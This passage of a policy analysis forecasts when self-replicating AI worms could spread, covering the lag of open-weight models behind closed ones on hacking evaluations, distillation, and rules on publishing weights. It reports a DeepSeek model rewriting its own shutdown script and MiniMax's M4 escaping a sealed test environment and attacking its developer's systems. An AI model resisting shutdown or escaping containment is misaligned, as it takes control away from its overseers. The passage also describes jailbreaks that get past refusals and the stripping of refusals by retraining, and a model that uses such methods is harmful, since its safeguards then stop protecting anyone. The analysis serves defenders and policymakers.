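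Such slow growth is a serious handicap on a company network, where defenders may remove copies sooner, but it matters less on a home device. Saxton's board warmed from 54 to 68 degrees while running a small model, but it kept doing its normal job without slowing down, so few people would notice the model running on a box behind the television.

### Will small models match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026?

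Zhou and Freeman estimate that small open-weight models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They add that small replicators "may be possible soon after".

The projection is rough. Its target comes from one model that passed four of five trials, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. No open-weight model between the small ones and GLM-5.2 passed, so the level a replicator needs could be somewhat lower than GLM-5.2's, which would bring the date forward. But a small model could match GLM-5.2 on general tests and still be worse at a long installation.

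According to Epoch AI, the best models that could run on a single top gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, in August 2025 roughly matched the most capable models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months before.

That delay is measured from the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2025 that large open-weight models trailed these by about three months on average, so small models were about three to nine months behind the large open-weight ones. GLM-5.2 was available by the time of Anthropic's October study, so at the same pace a small model would match it by July 2027 at the latest, and possibly before the end of 2026. The first half of 2027 seems a safer guess than December. A gaming GPU is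 much more powerful than a television box, so if a 30-billion-parameter model matched GLM-5.2, replicators would reach gaming PCs first.

### How quickly abilities get cheaper

Small models can improve very quickly without getting bigger. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 26% on GPQA Diamond in July 2024, about what guessing would give. Ten months later, a model of the same size from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 61%. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of a much larger model. This method lets a small model gain some of a large model's abilities without repeating most of the work that produced them.

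Prices show the same trend across more of the market. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

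But prices also fall because chips improve, companies serve many users at once, and models use fewer of their parameters for each token, none of which reduces the memory a copy needs. Roodman and Bye suggest that competition explains part of the decline too, since companies can charge extra when a level of performance is new. The cost of reaching a level falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

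Going from 744 billion parameters to 30 billion is a 25-fold reduction. Even if smaller models explained the whole fall in price, this would take 15 months at 13-fold a year, or nine months at the faster initial rate. If they explained only half of the fall (a 3.6-fold reduction in size each year), it would take two and a half years. The price data are therefore good evidence that the gap will close, but weak evidence that it will close as early as December 2026.

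The rate also depends on the task. Roodman and Bye found a fall of 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold in game-based puzzles. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, and another that found a fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but 3.23-fold on a second. None of Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks covers hacking or installing software, so the rate for self-replication could be well outside the range they found.

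### Why small models may be worse than their scores

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be longer than the scores suggest. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, listed in Epoch's own table, is a likely example. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, compared with 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. But on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 52% and Claude scored 77%.

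Most benchmark questions are also short and separate, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. An average score therefore doesn't show the small differences in reliability per step that determine whether a model can finish a long installation. The small models' failures in Zhou and Freeman's replication test fit this explanation.

A small model has other disadvantages outside of tests. It stores fewer facts about obscure devices, which are the kind a worm spreading through homes would meet. Evaluators usually test models at or near full precision and with plenty of memory, while a worm might have to run a 4-bit version with room for only a short record of what it has done, so some details would be missing when they were needed.

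Saxton gave a 1-billion-parameter model a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for any others. The model handled the kitchen light correctly, but then produced a command, with no sign of uncertainty, to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. It passed six of eight checks, a failure rate that would matter much more in an attack. Six prompts to one very small model are hardly a proper evaluation, but Saxton sensibly concludes that something outside the model has to check its commands.

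A worm's harness can do this checking. It can test whether a file arrived intact or a new copy responds, and make the model try again if not. The Toronto worm succeeded with a modest model largely because of such help. Newer small models can also beat older large ones, as Qwen3.6-27B beat Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade Research's tests. The weaknesses of small models justify adding some months to a date based on benchmarks, but not assuming that small replicators are many years away.

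### Large models on a few machines

A worm could use a large model now, without waiting for small models to catch up. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, enough to run GLM-5.2 at 4 bits with room left over. A worm could keep its model on a few such captured servers and put only the small agent program on other machines, as the Toronto worm did. Гоменюк describes a similar arrangement, where a large model handles strategy and assigns tasks to small models on weaker devices.

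Some attacks avoid the memory problem by spreading among agents that already have a model. Гоменюк cites ClawWorm, which Chinese researchers built in March 2026 and which succeeded 64.5% of the time.

Eight-GPU servers are expensive and much scarcer than television boxes, and their owners tend to monitor how they are used. An attacker who rented one would depend on a cloud company. Small models matter most because they would let a worm run without such servers, and defenders would then have to find its copies one device at a time.

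## How quickly open-weight models and other developers catch up

The most capable models are closed. Unless somebody steals one, a person who wants to build a worm has to wait until a developer publishes a model that is about as good. This wait is the open-weight lag. Estimates of it range from two to ten months, mainly because people use different tests and count from different dates.

### Matching scores and subtracting dates

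The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score on some test and find the first closed model that did at least as well:

lag = open model's release date − release date of the first closed model with at least the same score

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures open models' lag by how much earlier a leading model reached the same score on an index combining many benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long GLM-5.2's successors will need to reach that score.

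A small difference in score can greatly change the measured lag for a single model. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 151.6 in April 2026, a score that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months before. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would also have matched it, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Two points is within Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6, which runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

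Averaging over several models gives a more reliable estimate of the lag. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025, and at four months for January to May 2026. Four months may be too low, because the best open-weight models were 8 points behind on average over the same period. Epoch AI compares that to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

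The measured lag depends as much on the choice of dates as on the scores. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, came out seven and a half months after OpenAI released o3, which scores slightly higher. But OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it. Counted from the announcement, the lag is more than 11 months, although the released version may have differed from the announced one. Labs usually have a model for some time before they announce it, so the lag would be longer still if counted from the day the model first existed.

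Open-weight models can also have two release dates. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service in October 2026 and published the weights in November. November is the relevant date for self-replication, because a worm can't carry a model until its weights are available.

### Two months behind or eight?

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, is the best example of how much the measured gap between models depends on the test. DeepSeek's own results showed it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested it and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

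CAISI (2026) used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, here from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Converted to CAISI's points scale, the abilities were 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

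The model beat Opus 4.6 on a mathematics competition, 97% to 92%, and nearly matched it on the science exam GPQA Diamond, 90% to 91%. It did worse on hacking challenges, 32% to 46%, and on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, 44% to 60%. DeepSeek had left both of these tests out of its report. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so its figure is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's.

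*How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't easily tune a model for a private benchmark, or accidentally train it on the answers, because the questions and answers aren't public. An attack on an unfamiliar network is more like a private test, which is a reason to distrust the shortest estimates of the lag.

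### AISI's study of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most relevant measurements, because they cover hacking alone. Its first estimate of the lag appeared in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the models most likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking when they came out.

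One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 for somebody with one to three years of experience, 19 for somebody with three to ten, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

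The other part used simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't the best closed model even when it was new.

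Taking both parts together, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had given an estimate of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run, judging by their developers' advertised prices:

| Cost | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a simulated network | about $85 | about $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
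| One short task, compared with Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | – | $6.12 | – |
| One short task, compared with Opus 4.5 | – | $12.50 | – | $0.28 |

The costs per short task are based only on tasks that both models in the comparison solved every time. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but retrying doesn't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. For self-replication the difference hardly matters, since a worm needs both. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its most important caveat is that the models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched all came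 out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jump in April 2026. The study couldn't show whether open-weight models would make that jump too.

### Did open-weight models make the spring jump?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the British and American institutes tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in "The Last Ones", a multi-step cyberattack test, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.5, released three months earlier, did so in three of ten.

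Kimi K3 was much weaker at building attacks from known flaws. The institutes tested this with ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. In the most serious attacks, the attacker can run any code they like. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. They argue that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. Simple tricks got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making its model look dangerous, but Epoch AI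 obtained a similar result. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A worm with this skill could work out how to exploit a new flaw from the fix alone, even if nobody had published an explanation of the flaw.

Epoch AI's latest estimate of the lag is longer than Anthropic's. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two estimates may differ only because Epoch AI counted back from a later date than GLM-5.3's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the same result as a comparison with "today", and six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, around when Mythos Preview appeared.

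The strongest evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, which covers tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither model completed the hardest network, though GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had. Each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42.

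Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, but they show that an open-weight model has made the jump in capability seen in the spring. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the lag was about four months if measured to Kimi's release and five if measured to the publication of its weights. The lag could be somewhat longer if an older closed model would have done equally well. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". These networks again had no human defenders.

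The next table brings the hacking results together with the broader ones.

| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | benchmarks that DeepSeek reported | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" | more than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | five subjects, including private tests | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | general index | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 |
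| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | nearly 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's new simulated networks | 4 to 5 |

AISI thinks the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI thinks it grew from three months to four. Both could be right, because AISI measured hacking ability and Epoch AI measured general ability. But each trend is based on a few models, and a one-month change could easily be noise. The long attacks on simulated networks are the closest match to what a worm would have to do. Four to seven months is a sensible range for the lag, and the upper half is more likely for tasks that take many steps.

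### How followers catch up

Catching up is easier than leading because the leader's models show other developers what works. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it kept its training method secret, but everybody could see that training a model to reason step by step worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that Epoch AI describes as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also explained its method in a paper, so other developers could copy it.

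Reaching a given level of capability also takes less computing power each year. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower, with about an eleventh of the training computation by these estimates.

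Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, with far fewer chips than American developers have. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and that the amount added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of America's computing power is a little over two years behind in computing power. Chinese models are only months behind, so something other than chips must explain most of their catching up. The comparison is crude, because several American companies share the American total and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, but adjusting for this seems unlikely to shrink the gap from two years to six months.

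### How much is distillation?

American companies and politicians have a simpler explanation, that Chinese developers copy American models. A developer can distil a closed model by sending it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. AI companies' terms of service forbid this.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that month. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, didn't respond to Axios's request for comment. By November the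 House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

In 2025, DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge by saying that it hadn't copied on purpose and that any OpenAI output in its training data came from ordinary web pages. That could plausibly explain some of the resemblance between models, since the web is now full of AI-written text, but it doesn't explain thousands of fake accounts. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic had itself trained on pirated books and paid $1.5 billion to settle the resulting lawsuit. That may be hypocrisy, but it doesn't affect how much the distillation helped.

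Anthropic's figures suggest that distillation helped some companies much more than others. If an exchange averages 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Moonshot collected 17 billion tokens. It had trained its Kimi K2 model on about 15.5 trillion, roughly 900 times as many. But quantity is a poor measure of the benefit, because developers use distilled answers late in training, when a small number of good examples can teach a model how to work through a long task. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be less than a billion tokens, probably too few to be the main source of a leading model's ability, unless there were many more that Anthropic didn't detect.

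Distillation should also work badly for skills that the closed model refuses to show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a possible reason why Kimi K3 was good in general but bad at building attacks, since Claude and GPT models with their safeguards on won't write the attacks that a student model would need to learn from. This was a good explanation in July, but it looks weaker now because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks three months later, even though the US government had ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Moonshot must have developed the skill another way, most likely through trial-and-error training on hacking tasks, which a computer can check automatically and which need no teacher.

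Nobody has measured what the lag would be without distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. That is two to five months longer than AISI's four to seven months, and the increase would be due to both causes combined. Distillation therefore probably saves followers a few months, and stopping it would delay the spread of self-replicating AI but not prevent it.

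### Rival companies and states

Closed developers catch up with one another faster than open-weight developers catch up with them. In April 2026, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that people have found the two models about equal on a range of hacking benchmarks. By October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on the capabilities index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared the lead. At 14 points a year, that gap is less than three months of progress.

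When a second company builds a closed model with the same skill, there is one more company that could publish the weights or have them stolen, though the closed model doesn't itself give hobbyists the skill.

Companies and governments outside the United States can catch up too. In June the Chinese security company 360 Technology said it had built its own version of Mythos, Axios reported. This is a company's claim about its own product, but Kimi K3.1 Pro makes it much more plausible that a Chinese organisation could build such a model. A government with a few tens of thousands of good chips could also train the best open-weight model further for hacking, and the result might never appear on a public leaderboard.

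### Why the lag could grow or shrink

The best reason to expect a longer lag is that progress at the frontier has sped up. Suppose open and closed models both improve by 14 points a year, and open models are six months, or 7 points, behind. If closed models then improve by 28 points a year while open ones continue at 14, the gap after one year will be 21 points. Closed models gain 21 points in nine months at their new pace, so the lag will have grown from six months to nine. If AI is now speeding up AI research, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, the companies with the best models and the most chips should benefit most.

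Developers of closed models are also becoming more careful about who can use their strongest models, which makes distillation harder. Limits on chip exports have more effect as the best models require more computing power.

But the evidence from 2026 only weakly supports a growing lag. The jump in April was the kind of event that should have left open-weight models behind, but at least one of them caught up on AISI's networks in about five months. Followers can also speed up their own research with AI, including the American models they are trying to match. If American companies agree to slow down and Chinese companies don't, the lag will shrink. It could also end abruptly if a leading developer published its best model.

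Defenders should plan on having months before open-weight models catch up. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027. GPT-6 Astra had been released by October 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would bring an open-weight equivalent by May 2027, and a lag of nine months would bring one by July.

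### The forecast of an open rival to Fable

In June 2026 Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, said his company would likely have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, according to Axios. His forecast was close to the trend. Claude Fable 5 came out that month, and a lag of four to seven months would put a comparable open model between October 2026 and January 2027.

By early December the forecast was about right on timing, at least for hacking, but wrong about which company would catch up. Z.ai's September model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from the spring, before Fable 5 existed. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up at hacking with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in the same month as Fable 5. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level, but AISI tested only hacking, so it is less clear whether the model also rivals Fable 5 at other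 kinds of work. Anthropic has meanwhile released Fable 5.2, which scores 12 points higher than Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, or about ten months of progress at 14 points a year.

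## Decisions to publish model weights

Open-weight models catch up with closed ones only because developers choose to publish them. A handful of companies make most of these decisions, and they can't withdraw a model once its weights are published. Their release policies, and the laws that apply to them, could therefore hasten or delay the wide availability of self-replicating AI by months.

### What a developer gives up

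A company that keeps its weights private can watch how people use the model, block dangerous requests with separate filtering software, ban users and fix weaknesses as people find them. It can also switch the model off. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order worked because Anthropic controlled the computers the models ran on. If Moonshot received the same order about Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could close its own service and delete the download page, but everyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

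Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the company's filters, because those run on the company's servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% of the time without them.

A model keeps its refusals when its weights are published, because the developer trained it to refuse by showing it examples. Anyone with the weights can retrain it on examples of obeying. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3 70B in about half an hour on a single GPU. Only one person has to do this, since they can then upload the altered model for others.

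Attackers often don't need to go that far. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, but the institute got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Axios reported that users of Russian-language hacking forums told one another that GLM-5.2 would cooperate if they claimed to be protecting their company, and that some got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits.

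### Safeguards that could survive release

The most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

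Filtering is poorly suited to preventing self-replication. Customers want coding models to have most of the skills a worm needs. A developer could filter out descriptions of particular attacks, but a worm can look up flaws while running, as the Toronto worm did.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model hard to retrain. The developer simulates an attacker's retraining many times and adjusts the weights so that the retraining fails. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of retraining, but Qi, Wei and colleagues soon found that modest changes to the attack could defeat it. AISI thinks several safeguards together could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety.

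A developer can also withhold some of a model's abilities. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax announced M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that during testing M4 found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and is offering them only to a few Chinese research institutions.

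How long that restriction lasts depends on how MiniMax imposed it. An attacker would have to teach the public model the skills if it never learned them, but may be able to restore them easily if MiniMax trained the model to suppress them. Łucki and colleagues found in 2024 that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples could restore most of the dangerous knowledge that one leading method was supposed to have erased.

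Staged access, in which a developer offers a model through its own service before publishing the weights, gives the developer a chance to discover a dangerous ability while it can still withhold the weights. It also gives defenders time to patch, but it gives no protection after publication. Moonshot waited about a month before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A delay of that length helps companies that install updates promptly but does little for those that still haven't installed updates from the previous year.

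### Who publishes, and why

The Chinese companies behind most of the leading open-weight models have good commercial reasons for publishing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that open release attracts attention, investors and talented staff. It also suits companies that don't have enough chips to serve many users while training the next model, because other people can run the published model on their own hardware.

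Companies elsewhere also publish model weights. Mistral released those of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in late October 2026, and Amazon released those of Ergo on December 1. Amazon says businesses want to run a model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. It also rents out computing power, so it can profit from a model that it gives away. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can use Ergo through Amazon's cloud or download it from Hugging Face.

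The next table gives some of the results (in percent) that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench are public coding benchmarks. Amazon keeps the other two tests private, and the last one consists of very long tasks.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Amazon's coding test | Amazon's long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | open | 74.2 | 46.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
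| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 63.3 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 69.5 | 36.9 | 44.3 | 9.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | open | 59.1 | 30.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 65.2 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 58.3 | 80.8 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 69.2 | 13.1 | 55.3 | 7.3 |

On DeepSWE, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat the closed models, but on Amazon's long tasks, Opus 5.5 scores about three times as high as Ergo. Amazon chose the tests, but it had little reason to invent one on which its own model does so badly. As with GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests, the open models do worse relative to closed models on long tasks, which are closer to what a worm would have to do.

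Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their strongest models. They earn money by selling access, so safety and profit are both reasons to withhold the weights, and it's hard to tell how much each influences the decision. OpenAI and Google do publish the weights of smaller models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma.

### What test result would stop a release?

DeepSeek has the clearest public policy on publishing model weights. The policy, released on December 3, 2026, requires separate approval to publish a model's weights, even if the company already offers the model online. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes self-replication. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish, and will run these tests without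 the filters that protect its online service.

DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers for each risk:

| Tier | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the best open-weight model | the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | at least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | measures to reduce the risk, analysis of "red lines", and approval by an ethics committee |
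| L3 | at least equal to the leading closed models | the L2 approval, plus evidence that the remaining risk is well short of the red lines |

According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, DeepSeek won't publish a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Few developers of open-weight models have made such a specific commitment. However, ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on experts' judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis for L3 models. The committee's members come mostly from inside the company.

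The tiers also move whenever another developer publishes a model. In June 2026, a DeepSeek model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 would have been in or close to L3. Now that Moonshot has published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same model would be in L2, though it would be just as dangerous. A slightly weaker one would be in L1 and need only the usual assessment. The red lines are supposed to be fixed, but DeepSeek doesn't have to analyse them for an L1 model.

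OpenAI ran a tougher test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's "High" threshold in both areas. OpenAI took this as support for publishing the weights. This is the right kind of test, because it includes what an attacker could do after release. However, it can't show what the model could do with a much better harness, such as the Toronto worm's.

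Amazon's 2025 safety framework has a threshold for hacking but none for self-replication. Under the framework, Amazon commits not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards. For an open-weight model, only safeguards that still work after release should count. Z.ai and Moonshot matter more for when self-replicating AI becomes widely available, because their models have been better at hacking than Amazon's. ChinaTechNews calls DeepSeek's policy the first in China designed for publishing weights. If so, neither Z.ai nor Moonshot had a comparable policy when they published GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

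### Could the law delay a capable open model?

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose AI (GPAI) models from some of its paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, and developers who sign it agree to assess the risks continuously. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, and can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

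A withdrawal order would be too late once people had downloaded the weights, so the law can only delay a model by making its developer cautious before release. That could work with Mistral, which is based in Paris, and with Amazon, which has a large European business. A Chinese developer could skip the European market, and Europeans could still get the weights elsewhere.

The threshold may also miss some capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with a little over half that much computation. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would have to notice the model in time.

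#### The United States

US policy favours open models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to support them and left the decision to publish to the developer. An executive order in June 2026 then set up voluntary testing, under which the government can get access to certain models up to 30 days before release. In August, officials explained the details to AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Amazon therefore did not need to submit Ergo. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that open models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

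The exemption is backwards because it favors the kind of release that can't be reversed. If testers find a problem in a closed model a week after release, the developer can still withdraw it. Published weights can't be recalled, so testing an open-weight model is useful mainly before release. The exemption made more sense when American open models were well behind the closed ones. They mostly still are, but the exemption should be changed before one catches up.

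Export controls are a stronger tool. In the June action against Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated giving somebody access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this position novel. If giving foreigners access is an export, putting the weights on a public website probably is too, and the department could try to forbid it. However, US export rules have long excluded most published software and technology, so a developer would have a good argument in court.

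The department could delay an American open model this way for weeks or longer. It has no such power over Moonshot or Z.ai. It could press American websites to remove those companies' models, but Chinese sites host the same files.

#### China

China's rules matter most for when self-replicating AI will be widely available, because they bind Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), already requires companies to register before exporting any of these technologies, while the final list is pending.

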